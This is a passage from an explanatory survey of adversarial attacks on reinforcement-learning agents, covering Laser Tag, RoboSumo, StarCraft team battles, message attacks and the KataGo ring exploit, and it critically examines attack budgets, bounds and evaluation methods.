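One of their two games was Laser Tag, in which two agents move around a grid with obstacles and try to hit each other with a beam of light. When an agent scores a hit, it gains a point and the other agent loses one. The game is symmetric, so an attacker with an average return above zero is outperforming its victim. An attack counted as successful if it passed this threshold.

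Against self-play victims, the attackers' average return rose above zero in fewer than 15 million steps, less than 60 per cent of the length of the victim's own training. Against victims trained with a population of 80, this took almost twice as long. Czempin and Gleave also tested populations of 20, 40 and 60, and found that larger populations generally delayed the attack more, although the curves were noisy and the added delay shrank as the populations grew.

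This defence takes $n+1$ times as many training steps as the victim alone, because each of the $n$ opponents trains for as long as the victim. With 80 opponents, that is 81 × 25 million, or about two billion steps, while the attacker needs only roughly 15 million more steps to overcome the defence.

The averages also combine very different results, since some self-play victims were robust and others were easy to exploit. The time at which the average return rises above zero can also differ from the time a typical attacker needs to start winning. If three attackers had returns of 5, −1 and −1, their average would be 1, although two of them were still losing.

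The ranking of the victims changed when the attackers trained for longer. After about 20 million steps, the average attacker got worse against self-play victims, while attackers facing population-trained victims kept improving and eventually did better than those facing self-play victims. The later decline does little to protect self-play victims, because a real attacker can keep its best version from training. The attackers' returns at 50 million steps, which make self-play look safer, are therefore less informative here than the number of steps before the first success.

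Simple Push, the second game, has two landmarks, a target and a decoy. Only the defender knows which is which, so the aggressor has to work it out, partly by watching the defender. The aggressor earns more when it is close to the target and the defender is far away. The attack failed in the original game. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which each agent could send one of 50 messages. The rewards did not depend on the messages, and an optimal player would ignore them, but attackers in the defender's role now earned almost twice as much as a normal defender.

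Czempin and Gleave tested populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in Simple Push and found no clear difference between them, so they combined the results for all 60 attackers. On average, the attackers needed at least 25 million steps of training, as many as the victim, to do better against it than its training opponents did. Even then the attack was not particularly strong. Using two opponents only triples the training required, so the defence was far more efficient here than in Laser Tag. Czempin and Gleave suggest this may be because Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies for a population to cover.

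Counting steps is especially useful when the defender can limit access, for example by offering the agent only through an online service that caps the number of games. But the count depends on the attack used. A more efficient attack could succeed sooner against the same victim, and a given defence might not slow both attacks by the same amount.

### Control for part of the time

Attackers with unlimited computing may still be unable to control the other agent completely. Liu and colleagues use the degree of control as the attack budget. Let $\hat\pi_\alpha$ be the policy the other agent would normally follow and $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ the attacker's policy. At each time step, the attacker's policy acts with probability $\epsilon$ and the normal policy acts otherwise:

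$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s)$$

A budget of 0 means no attack, and a budget of 1 means the attacker has full control, as in the 2019 experiments. The normal policy is fixed, like the victim's, so the attacker still faces a single-agent problem. In team games, a budget may instead limit the number of agents or time steps affected.

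They then define a version of exploitability for a given budget:

$$\text{Expl}_\epsilon(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\tilde\pi_\alpha} V\big(\pi_\nu,\; (1-\epsilon)\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon\tilde\pi_\alpha\big)$$

where $V$ is the victim's expected discounted return. A lower score means a more robust victim. As with the worst-case convention described earlier, the formula leaves out the game value.

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors victim that plays rock half the time normally faces an opponent that chooses uniformly at random. The victim breaks even against that opponent, but loses an average of 0.25 per game when the attacker takes control and plays paper. With a budget of $\epsilon = 0.3$, the attacker has control 30% of the time, so the victim's average loss is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 per game, compared with 0.25 under full control.

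Now suppose the normal opponent always plays scissors instead, so the victim gains 0.25 whenever the attacker is not in control. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the victim averages 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.10, and its score is −0.10. The victim has not changed, so scores under partial control are comparable only if the budget and the other agent's normal policy are both the same.

### How much harm a budget allows

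If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues prove that an attack with budget $\epsilon$ can change the victim's expected return by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The proof first limits how far the attack can shift the mix of states that the agents visit. It then adds the effect of this shift on the victim's rewards to the direct effect of the attacker's actions.

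The formula is correct but usually uninformative. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows a loss of 2,000. But a victim that earned the maximum reward at every step would have a return of only $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so it could never lose more than 100. The bound says something new only when it is below this maximum, which requires

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}$$

or 0.005 in this case. That is control of fewer than one step in 200. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Bansal and colleagues used for their robots, the threshold is 0.0025. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not be tight when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but most games of any length need a discount factor in that range.

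A tighter bound comes from considering when the attacker first gains control. Until then, the game proceeds exactly as it would without an attack. The probability that the attacker has acted by step $t$ is $1-(1-\epsilon)^{t+1}$, and the victim can lose at most 1 at any step. Its total loss is therefore no more than

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^{t+1}\right] = \frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon)}$$

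The victim's expected loss equals this limit in some games, such as one where it earns 1 per step until the first hostile action and nothing from then on. The table compares the two bounds for $\gamma = 0.99$, where the maximum return is 100.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Bound of Liu and colleagues | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 33.4 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 91.7 |
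| 0.3 | 6,000 | 97.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from their bound that an attacker needs a sufficiently large budget to do significant damage. In the worst case, though, that budget can be very small. If a single hostile action can ruin the rest of the game, an attacker who controls one step in a hundred can halve the victim's return. Whether a small budget is safe depends on how well the victim can recover, so an evaluator has to test it in the game itself.

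### Partial control in poker and wrestling

Liu and colleagues also use the budget in a defence. They train the victim and the attacker together but make the attacker learn much faster, so the victim always trains against something close to its current worst case. In the most thorough version, the attacker computes a complete best response before each small change to the victim. They prove that the victim's average exploitability over training approaches the lowest possible value. The proof covers policies stored as tables of probabilities in games with finitely many states, not the neural networks in their robot experiments.

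In Kuhn poker, victims trained against exact best responses had the lowest exploitability, averaged over five seeds, and varied least. Victims trained against a fast enough attacker came close, and those trained at the same speed as their attacker did worse. The paper plots these results without giving final values, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

In RoboSumo, the researchers trained attackers for 20 million steps and scored them by their win rate plus half their tie rate. The table gives the attacker's score for different combinations of budgets. The defence budget is the amount of control the attacker had while the victim was training.

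| Victim's training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Defence budget 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Defence budget 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Defence budget 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

More control clearly helped against the undefended victim. The harm done by the smallest budget is less clear, because the table doesn't include the normal opponent's score. If the two agents were evenly matched before the attack, that score would be about 0.5, and a budget of 0.3 would have added only 0.09. The scores also don't distinguish an attacker that ties every bout from one that wins half and loses half, since both get 0.5.

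For each attack budget, the victim that had trained with the same budget did best. Underestimating the budget hurt the victim more than overestimating it. Training for full control and then facing a budget of 0.3 raised the attacker's score from 0.38 to 0.44, while training for a budget of 0.3 and then facing full control raised it from 0.50 to 0.71. These figures suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget should assume a high one.

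Liu and colleagues measured stealth separately, as the statistical distance between the victim's observations with and without the attack. In all three RoboSumo match-ups, this distance was smaller for budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 than for full control, meaning that the victim's observations changed less overall. They did not test whether a monitoring system would miss the attack.

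## Attacks on cooperating teams

In a cooperative game such as SMAC, all the agents on the victim's side share one reward, so an evaluator can measure an attack by how much it reduces the team's reward or number of wins. The largest possible loss is informative only when the attacker has a limited budget. An attacker who could choose every agent's action at every step could get the whole team killed, and the team's score would then be the same however well it had trained.

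### Worst-case loss under a budget

Suppose that at step $t$ the attacker interferes with a set $M_t$ of agents and adds a disturbance $\delta^i_t$ to what each agent $i$ in the set observes. A budget can limit how many agents the attacker reaches at once, how many steps it attacks, and how large each disturbance is:

$$|M_t| \le m, \qquad \sum_t \mathbf{1}[M_t \neq \emptyset] \le K, \qquad \lVert \delta^i_t \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

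The last quantity is the largest change to any single number in the observation. Let $\mathcal{B}(m, K, \epsilon)$ be the set of all attacks within these limits. If a team with joint policy $\pi$ has a mean return of $J(\pi)$ when undisturbed and $J(\pi, a)$ under attack $a$, its worst-case loss is

$$L(\pi; m, K, \epsilon) = J(\pi) - \min_{a \in \mathcal{B}(m, K, \epsilon)} J(\pi, a)$$

If the attacker replaces actions instead of disturbing observations, the size limit $\epsilon$ drops out, since an action is either forced or it isn't.

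The worst-case loss can't be negative, because doing nothing is within every budget. It also can't shrink when a limit is loosened, because the attacker can leave part of its budget unused. As with exploitability, a trained attack gives only a lower bound on this loss. If a trained attack does less harm with a larger budget, it falls short of the worst case at that budget.

### Four steps in a battle

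*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that forces agents' actions for a few steps per battle. The attacker first picks one agent at random and makes it take the action to which the team's value network gives the lowest value. It then works out which teammates would change their behaviour most in response, and forces their actions for the next three steps. A separate network predicts how the battle will develop and helps the attacker choose when to start. The attacker needs access to the team's value network.

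The victims trained with QMIX, a standard method in which agents learn a value for the team's joint action and use it to choose their individual actions. The researchers compared Wolfpack with random interference and with EGA, an earlier method that combines several attackers, each targeting one agent at a time. The table gives the team's win rate, averaged over five training seeds.

| Battle | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
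|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 99.2% | 69.6% | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 99.2% | 91.4% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| 5 mixed units a side | 98.0% | 80.4% | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| 8 marines a side | 97.6% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| 9 mixed units a side | 99.1% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| 10 mixed units a side | 99.2% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 10.4% |

With eight marines, a single four-step Wolfpack attack made a team that nearly always won lose nearly every time. EGA did no better than random interference in this battle. EGA appears to have harmed the three stalkers more than Wolfpack did, but its results there had a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds, so that ranking is uncertain.

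The budget counts attacked steps, regardless of how many agents the attacker controls at each step. With three follow-up agents, the default for eight marines, a Wolfpack attack forces 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions in four steps. An attacker that targets one agent at a time could force only four. Part of Wolfpack's advantage over EGA may therefore come from attacking more agents.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Wolfpack cut the win rate to 31.0 per cent in the battle with three marines, compared with 66.5 for EGA, even though the paper's cap allows at most one follow-up agent there. The choice of targets and timing also mattered in larger battles. The attack on eight marines became weaker when the researchers chose its starting steps at random, or targeted the agents nearest to the first one instead of those expected to react most.

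### One agent or all of them

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, introduced AdapAM, which disturbs the observations of a single agent at each step. The attack uses the state of the game to choose the agent and the harmful action it should take, then searches for a small change in the agent's observation that will produce this action. Since the attacker can't inspect the agent's network, it runs this search on an imitation of the network trained from recorded observations and actions.

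The attack is black-box in this sense, but it still assumes a powerful attacker. The part that chooses targets uses the full game state, which no single agent sees, and the threat model lets the attacker control agents' actions while it trains.

The victims were again QMIX teams. The table gives their win rates in six tasks when each attack acts at every step. MASafe disturbs the observations of every agent, AMCA targets important agents, and Lin disturbs one fixed agent. AMI also targets one fixed agent, but controls its actions directly.

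| Task | No attack | AdapAM | MASafe | AMCA | AMI | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines a side | 100% | 0% | 6% | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| 9 mixed units a side | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 16% | 21% |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94% | 28% | 23% | 31% | 39% | 47% |

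MASafe did more damage than AdapAM in the two largest battles, but it also disturbed more agents, and by larger amounts. With 27 marines, it disturbed all 27 at every step, while AdapAM disturbed one. MASafe's disturbances were at least twice as large in every task. These two results therefore don't show which method is better at finding harmful disturbances. A fair test would have both methods disturb the same number of agents by the same amount.

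In the smaller tasks, the same difference in budgets strengthens the conclusion, because AdapAM did at least as much damage as MASafe with fewer agents and smaller disturbances. But as Chen and colleagues describe it, MASafe applies random disturbances, so it doesn't need a trained attacker, an advantage that these budgets leave out.

Chen and colleagues take AdapAM's small deficit in the large battles as evidence that choosing the right agent matters. A comparison with Lin is more direct evidence, because both attacks disturb one agent at a time. With 27 marines, the team won 47 per cent of battles against Lin, which always targets the same agent, and 28 per cent against AdapAM, which can change its target. The two attacks also construct the disturbance differently, so the choice of agent may not explain the whole gap. AMI's results also suggest that the choice of agent matters. AMI controls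 an agent's actions, so it can make the agent do anything a false observation could, but it did less damage than AdapAM in all six tasks, probably because it could not change its target.

### Attackers who know less

AdapAM's attacker has to record what the agents see and what they do. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much harm an attacker can do with less information. They tested two attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six in which robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six StarCraft battles. Most of the victims trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In the main experiments, the attacker disturbed every agent at every step, and only $\epsilon$, the limit on the size of the disturbance, varied.

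The Misalign attack uses the agents' observations but not their actions. Agents that see the same situation have related observations, so a network can learn to predict one agent's observation from the others'. The attack looks for small changes to the observations that maximize the prediction error. In a battle, for example, each agent might see a different enemy as the weakest, so the team would fail to concentrate its fire.

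The Hadamard attack has no read access, so it adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation, with the patterns at right angles to one another. If two agents each see the two coordinates of a target, one pattern could be $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ and the other $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. Their dot product is $\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^2 = 0$, so the attack pushes the agents' beliefs about the target in perpendicular directions.

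Andam and colleagues compared these attacks with a white-box attack, an attack based on imitating the agents, and several kinds of random noise. For each $\epsilon$ they kept whichever noise hurt the team most, which makes the random baseline hard to beat. In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack, though an attacker who couldn't try both new attacks would not know which to use. In two StarCraft battles, Misalign came close to the white-box attack. Hadamard did worse in StarCraft, barely improving on noise in half of the battles.

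Further tests limited the number of agents the attacker could disturb. The researchers applied the Hadamard patterns either to agents chosen at random or to those whose observations were easiest to predict from their teammates'. Both versions disturbed the same number of agents by the same amount, so comparing them is a much cleaner test of target selection than comparing AdapAM with MASafe. Targeting the most predictable agents lowered the team's return more than random selection did, by an extra 11.5 per cent of its undisturbed value on average in the foraging tasks and about 6 per cent in the warehouse and StarCraft tasks. The largest extra drop was 58 per cent, in a foraging task where agents can collect food only by acting together. In a few settings, targeting the most predictable agents made the attack slightly weaker than random selection.

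The same size limit $\epsilon$ can mean different attack budgets in two games, because a change of 0.1 is large for a number that runs from 0 to 1 but small for one that runs from 0 to 10.

Andam and colleagues also measured episode length. In one foraging task, Misalign made episodes almost four times as long. Robots that take four times as long to finish a job use more energy and get less done, but return alone would not show much of this harm, because a team that eventually finds all the food may lose little reward. At small values of $\epsilon$, though, the attack sometimes shortened episodes by up to 10 per cent.

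### When the win rate reaches zero

AdapAM, MASafe and AMCA all reduced the win rate of a team of nine mixed StarCraft units to zero. The attacks may still differ in strength, but evaluators can't see this from the win rate because it can't fall any further, a problem called a *floor effect*. For example, one attack might defeat a team every time by acting on 10 per cent of steps, while another has to act on 80 per cent. If evaluators let both act on every step, the attacks look equally strong.

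The same problem hid differences between victims in an experiment from *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Their attack divides the team into two groups and hides each group from the other by setting the relevant parts of the observations to zero. It also forces agents in the smaller group to take actions as unrelated as possible to what the other group is doing, which often makes them retreat.

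The table shows win rates for teams trained in different ways, in the battle with three marines on each side. WALL trains a team against the Wolfpack attack, and IBAL trains it against the interaction-breaking attack.

| Team's training | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 96.0% | 62.5% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Random noise in observations | 96.9% | 54.2% | 44.8% | 0.0% |
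| Random forced actions | 96.8% | 83.3% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| WALL | 97.2% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| IBAL | 98.6% | 89.0% | 70.1% | 78.3% |

Against Wolfpack, a team trained with WALL won more than twice as often as an ordinary team, although WALL appears worthless in the last column. WALL may also give some protection against a milder version of the interaction-breaking attack, but one can't tell from a win rate of zero. The teams that never won also have standard deviations of zero in that column, because a win rate can't go below zero. This doesn't mean that the measurement is precise.

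The interaction-breaking attack also had a much larger budget than Wolfpack. In this battle it forced one marine's action at every step and also hid the groups from each other, while a Wolfpack attack lasted four steps. The comparison therefore does not establish that breaking up a team's interaction is more harmful per step than Wolfpack's choice of targets. But it shows that WALL's protection depends on the attack, since a team that had learned to withstand one kind of interference could not withstand a heavier kind.

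An evaluator can avoid the floor of zero wins by tightening the attack budget until most teams win some battles. Another option is to report the smallest budget that brings the win rate below a fixed level such as 50 per cent, much as Czempin and Gleave counted the training steps an attack needed to succeed. A third is to use a measure that can keep falling after the win rate reaches zero, such as return. In SMAC, a team earns reward for damaging and killing enemies even in a battle it loses. Against nine mixed units, the QMIX team's return fell from 20 to 9.02 under AdapAM, 9.36 under MASafe and 10.34 under AMCA, although all three win rates were zero. The differences between the attacks are small and may be due to chance.

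Lee and colleagues also tested teams with one or two units disabled from the start. This is a useful baseline for attacks on single agents, like the lifeless opponent in Gleave and colleagues' experiments. A team trained with IBAL still won 88 per cent of battles with one of its eight marines disabled. An attack that takes over one marine and lowers the win rate no further has only removed the marine from the fight, not turned it against its team.

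### Attacks on messages

Agents in a team often send each other messages, which an attacker can also target. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied an attacker who alters some of the messages one agent receives. The attacker has white-box access, can choose a different victim at each attacked step, and can change a message by a distance of at most 1. The experiments covered five environments and kept the share of attacked steps close to 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

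In the largest environment, up to 20 cars cross four junctions, and each can only stop or go. The team loses 10 points for every collision and a little for every step a car spends on the road. Without an attack, its average reward was −28.2. The table gives the reward under five attacks when the cars share their observations. The first two attacks are new and use the gradients of the victim's network to choose the messages, the victim and when to attack. The other three combine timing rules from earlier work on single agents with a random choice of messages.

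| Attack | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours actions in proportion to how bad the victim rates them | −169.8 | −210.6 | −190.4 |
| Aims for the action the victim rates worst | −152.2 | −218.4 | −177.6 |
| Strikes when the victim's best and worst actions differ most in value | −110.5 | −188.7 | −261.1 |
| Strikes when the victim's best action has a high value | −68.8 | −58.0 | −43.6 |
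| Strikes according to the ratio of the highest and lowest values | −29.1 | −29.4 | −29.2 |

A different attack is strongest at each attack rate, although the top two are close at 50 per cent. The value-difference rule is well below both new attacks at 25 per cent but is the strongest by a wide margin at 75 per cent. Evaluators therefore need to report the attack rate when they claim that one attack is stronger than another.

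Both new attacks did less damage at a rate of 75 per cent than at 50, so they were not making the best use of the larger budget. The value-difference rule did far more damage at 75 per cent, which confirms this.

How often an attack changes the victim's action is a poor measure of the harm it does. The ratio rule changed the victim's action at every step it attacked, but the team's reward hardly changed. The value-difference rule changed the action at 96 per cent of attacked steps and, at the highest attack rate, raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to 22. The ratio rule must have been changing actions at moments when it made little difference whether the car stopped or went.

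Some attacks made the team perform better. In a simple navigation game where three agents have to find and reach a landmark, the team's average reward was 1.56 without an attack. When the attacker acted on 25 per cent of steps, none of the eight attacks tested lowered the reward, and five raised it to around 2.0. On average, more agents also reached the goal. At 75 per cent, all eight lowered the reward.

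Standen and colleagues attribute the improvement to local optima, meaning that the agents had learned behaviour that was good but not the best available. An agent that keeps searching the wrong area, for example, may do better when an attack sends it elsewhere. The attacks choose harmful actions using the victim's own estimates of value, so they work as intended only if those estimates are accurate. If the victim underrates a good action, an attack can improve its performance by pushing it towards that action. The researchers acknowledge that this undermines their assumption of a well-trained team.

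When an attack raises a team's reward, the evaluator should check how well the team plays without the attack. The reward lost to an attack depends on this, and a poorly trained team may have little reward to lose. The evaluator could also test occasional random actions in place of the attack. If they also raised the reward, the gain would have little to do with the attack's design.

The way a team communicates also affects how much an attack lowers its reward. Standen and colleagues repeated the experiments with RIAL, a method in which agents learn to send messages from a small set. In the same traffic game, the worst attack lowered the RIAL team's reward from −25.8 to −32.8, compared with a fall from −28.2 to −261.1 for the team that shared observations.

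Part of the reason may be that the attacker can change a message by a distance of at most 1. Each RIAL message is one of four pairs of numbers, with each number either 1 or −1, so the two closest messages are a distance of 2 apart, and the attack can't move a message more than halfway to another. If the receiver rounded each message to the nearest valid one, it would recover the original, except in an exact tie. Standen and colleagues suggest this kind of defence but don't test it. An attacker with a limit above 2 could replace one valid message with another, which rounding would not correct.

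### Hostile teams and bystanders

A team can also face another team. In the predator-prey experiments of Ma and colleagues, the victims are predators that trained together, and the attacker controls the prey. The attacker can make only legal moves. Depending on the experiment, it also fails to observe some predators at random, cannot see beyond a certain distance, or loses sight of agents inside a forest.

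SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of predators an attacking agent can see. With three predators, for example, each prey has four policies and switches between them as predators come into view or disappear. Some of these situations are rare, so the policies share some of their training experience.

Ma and colleagues scored the predators by combining how often they caught the prey with how many times they collided with it. SUB-PLAY cut this score to 52 per cent of its normal value when observations were missing at random, 56 per cent when distance limited the view, and 59 per cent with the forest. These reductions were 27 to 50 per cent larger than those from the 2019 attack adapted to teams.

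The normal value comes from games against prey that move in a straight line at a fixed speed and change direction at random after a collision. Almost any prey that had learned to run away would lower the predators' score, so the fall to 52 per cent overstates how much of the damage is specific to these predators. The comparison with other trained prey is more informative.

The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators, and in some settings it worked better with a quarter of the observations missing than with a full view. Ma and colleagues suggest that the missing observations simplified the attacker's input. If so, the attacker with a full view had a harder learning problem and solved it less well.

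An attacker might also control an agent that belongs to neither side, such as a third car near a junction where two others are coordinating. The victims' reward doesn't depend directly on what happens to this car, but the car can block a lane or lead them to expect a turn it never makes. The attack budget is the set of legal moves open to the third car. To measure the harm, an evaluator would compare the victims' return when the car is hostile with their return when it drives normally. A further test without the car would show how much its presence alone lowers their return. If the evaluator compared the hostile car only with an empty road, the result would count ordinary traffic delays as damage from the attack.

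## Whether the attacker found a weakness or simply plays better

A blocker in You Shall Not Pass might win 86 per cent of its games because it blocks any runner well. It might instead win by getting under the runner's feet and tripping it, or by lying on the ground in a pose that makes this particular runner's network send bad commands to its legs, so that the runner falls over untouched. The win rate would be the same in each case, but the runner's designers would need to fix different things.

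Winning after little training suggests that the attacker found a weakness, but this evidence is indirect. Several other tests examine how the attacker wins or which opponents it beats.

### Blinding the victim

Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" copy of each victim. The copy has the same network and still senses its own body and any contact with the opponent, but its input for the opponent's position is fixed at a typical starting pose. They then tested the same opponents, without retraining them, against the original and masked versions of the victim that plays the runner.

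| Blocker | Stops the ordinary runner | Stops the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

An opponent whose body trips a runner should also trip a masked runner, which can't see it, and probably more often. The adversary almost never stopped the masked runner, so physical interference can't explain most of its wins against the unmasked one. The normal opponent, which serves as a control, won more often against the masked runner, so masking did not simply produce a better runner. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear pattern in the other games.

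Masking shows that the attack works through what the victim sees, but so do some ordinary skills. A footballer's feint works by misleading the goalkeeper, and it wouldn't fool a blindfolded one. The stronger evidence of a flaw is that the runner could beat this adversary 99 per cent of the time simply by ignoring it.

The test has no obvious equivalent in Go, since a player that can't see the opponent's stones doesn't know which points are free.

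### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of two layers of each victim's network, 128 numbers per time step. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as overlapping clusters (20 in this case), to the activations from play against one normal opponent. The fitted model can estimate how likely any new set of activations is. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely of all.

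Unlikely activations do not explain the losses on their own, because they show only that something is unfamiliar to the victim, and most unfamiliar opponents were harmless. An opponent that moved at random produced activations only slightly more likely than the adversary's, and it won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Humans, even other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random player's. Gleave and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the activations, in which the adversary's points lie well apart from a normal opponent's. They tried eight settings for the map and kept the one that gave the clearest picture, so the maps are better as illustrations than as evidence.

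Wang and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison in Go. They took positions containing the kind of ring that the cyclic adversary attacks, then broke the ring by recolouring or moving one or two stones, while keeping essentially the same player ahead, the same best move and the same fate for each group. Many KataGo networks still judged the two boards very differently. The clearest differences were in two or three channels of the network's 26th layer, where a channel is a grid with one value for each point on the board.

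The same channels changed after KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions. They did not stand out when the researchers moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken. These results link the misjudgement to rings rather than to strange boards in general. They don't prove that the channels cause it, because the networks with and without the ring training already differ from about the 21st layer onward. A causal test would have to alter the channels and check whether KataGo's judgement improved.

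KataGo's forecasts during a game provide simpler evidence of a weakness. Against the cyclic-adversary, it typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. If the adversary were simply the stronger player, KataGo's estimate would more often fall over many moves. In 250 games against the pass-adversary, KataGo forecast after its final move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, but it lost by an average of 86. The adversary's network forecast the final score of those games with a typical error of about 2 points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo's, so the positions were not inherently hard to judge.

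### A ranking that goes in a circle

The adversaries beat KataGo but lose to people whom KataGo beats, so a single number can't measure how strong each Go player is. A novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat the cyclic-adversary with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the pass-adversary even more easily. The cyclic-adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on KGS, an online Go server, and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

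The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. Wang and colleagues set out to find this kind of non-transitivity. General skill carries over across opponents, so a player more skilled than KataGo should also beat the novice. An attacker that beats KataGo but loses to the novice must depend on something KataGo does that the novice doesn't.

The adversary's games against people may understate its strength, because its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the adversaries also transfer poorly to other KataGo networks.

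A weakness can also exist without a cycle. A professional who learned to attack rings would beat both KataGo and novices, so there would be no cycle, but KataGo would still have the same flaw.

Evaluators can look for non-transitivity by playing every policy against every other and recording the results in a cross-play table. If one rating per player explained the results, the opponents would rank in the same order in every column. In the masking table above, the order reverses, since the adversary is the better blocker against the ordinary runner but by far the worse one against the masked runner.

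The adversary's results are far from what an ordinary difference in strength would produce under Elo ratings. Under Elo, replacing one blocker with another multiplies the odds of stopping any runner by a fixed factor. Against the ordinary runner, the adversary's odds are 0.86/0.14 ≈ 6.1 and the normal opponent's are 0.47/0.53 ≈ 0.89, so the factor is about 6.9. Against the masked runner, the normal opponent's odds are 0.78/0.22 ≈ 3.5. The adversary's odds should therefore be about 25, a win rate of 96 per cent, but it won only 1 per cent of the time.

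A similar reversal appears among KataGo's own networks. Late in its training, the pass-adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against Latest without search, but only about 22 per cent against a network from roughly a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. A generally strong player would have done at least as well against this weaker network.

A cross-play table can show a cycle only if it includes the players that form the cycle. KataGo's training site rates the project's networks from about two million games and uses a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". But the networks play only each other, so the ratings would not show a weakness against an opponent that plays like a novice and attacks rings of stones.

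### Could an amateur have saved the game?

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called *human robustness*. A program fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at moments in the game chosen by an all-knowing observer, could consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result without hindsight. Failing suggests a weakness in the program rather than a stronger opponent, because an amateur's help would be of little use against a better player.

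KataGo fails this test against the ring attacks. In the main variants, the adversary has a small group of stones inside the ring, and an amateur could save the ring by capturing that group first. Tseng and colleagues judge from the positions, where the defence is easy to see, that amateurs would defend correctly virtually every time. In a real trial, being handed the board would hint that something was wrong, so the experimenters should also hand it over at harmless moments.

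### What transfer measures

An attack that works on victims it never trained against exploits something those victims share. Wang and colleagues played the cyclic-adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted their replies with KataGo's network, so many of its predictions must have been wrong.

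Win rates this low give no useful lower bound on exploitability, but they are far higher than a novice could achieve, since even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, points out that a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the world's top 250. He adds that the adversary won its games against these programs by attacking rings. The result is good evidence that the other programs have the flaw, though it doesn't show how easily a better attacker could exploit it.

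Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, provided some evidence that the attacker found a weakness. Pelrine learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo, then the strongest bot available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone, so Pelrine's general skill can't account for the win.

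The adversary's win rate measures how well one fixed network does with the wrong model of its opponent, while Pelrine's measures how well the strategy works for a strong player who can adapt it. Against Leela Zero, the adversary won 6 per cent of its games, while Pelrine won 6 of 9, according to the project's page *Human games*. Leela Zero searched less in Pelrine's nine games (4,096 visits per move, compared with up to 40,000 against the adversary), which may explain part of the gap, but Pelrine also beat it when it used 100,000 visits. An evaluator with only the adversary's results might have concluded that Leela Zero was nearly immune to the strategy.

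### Attacking the repaired victim

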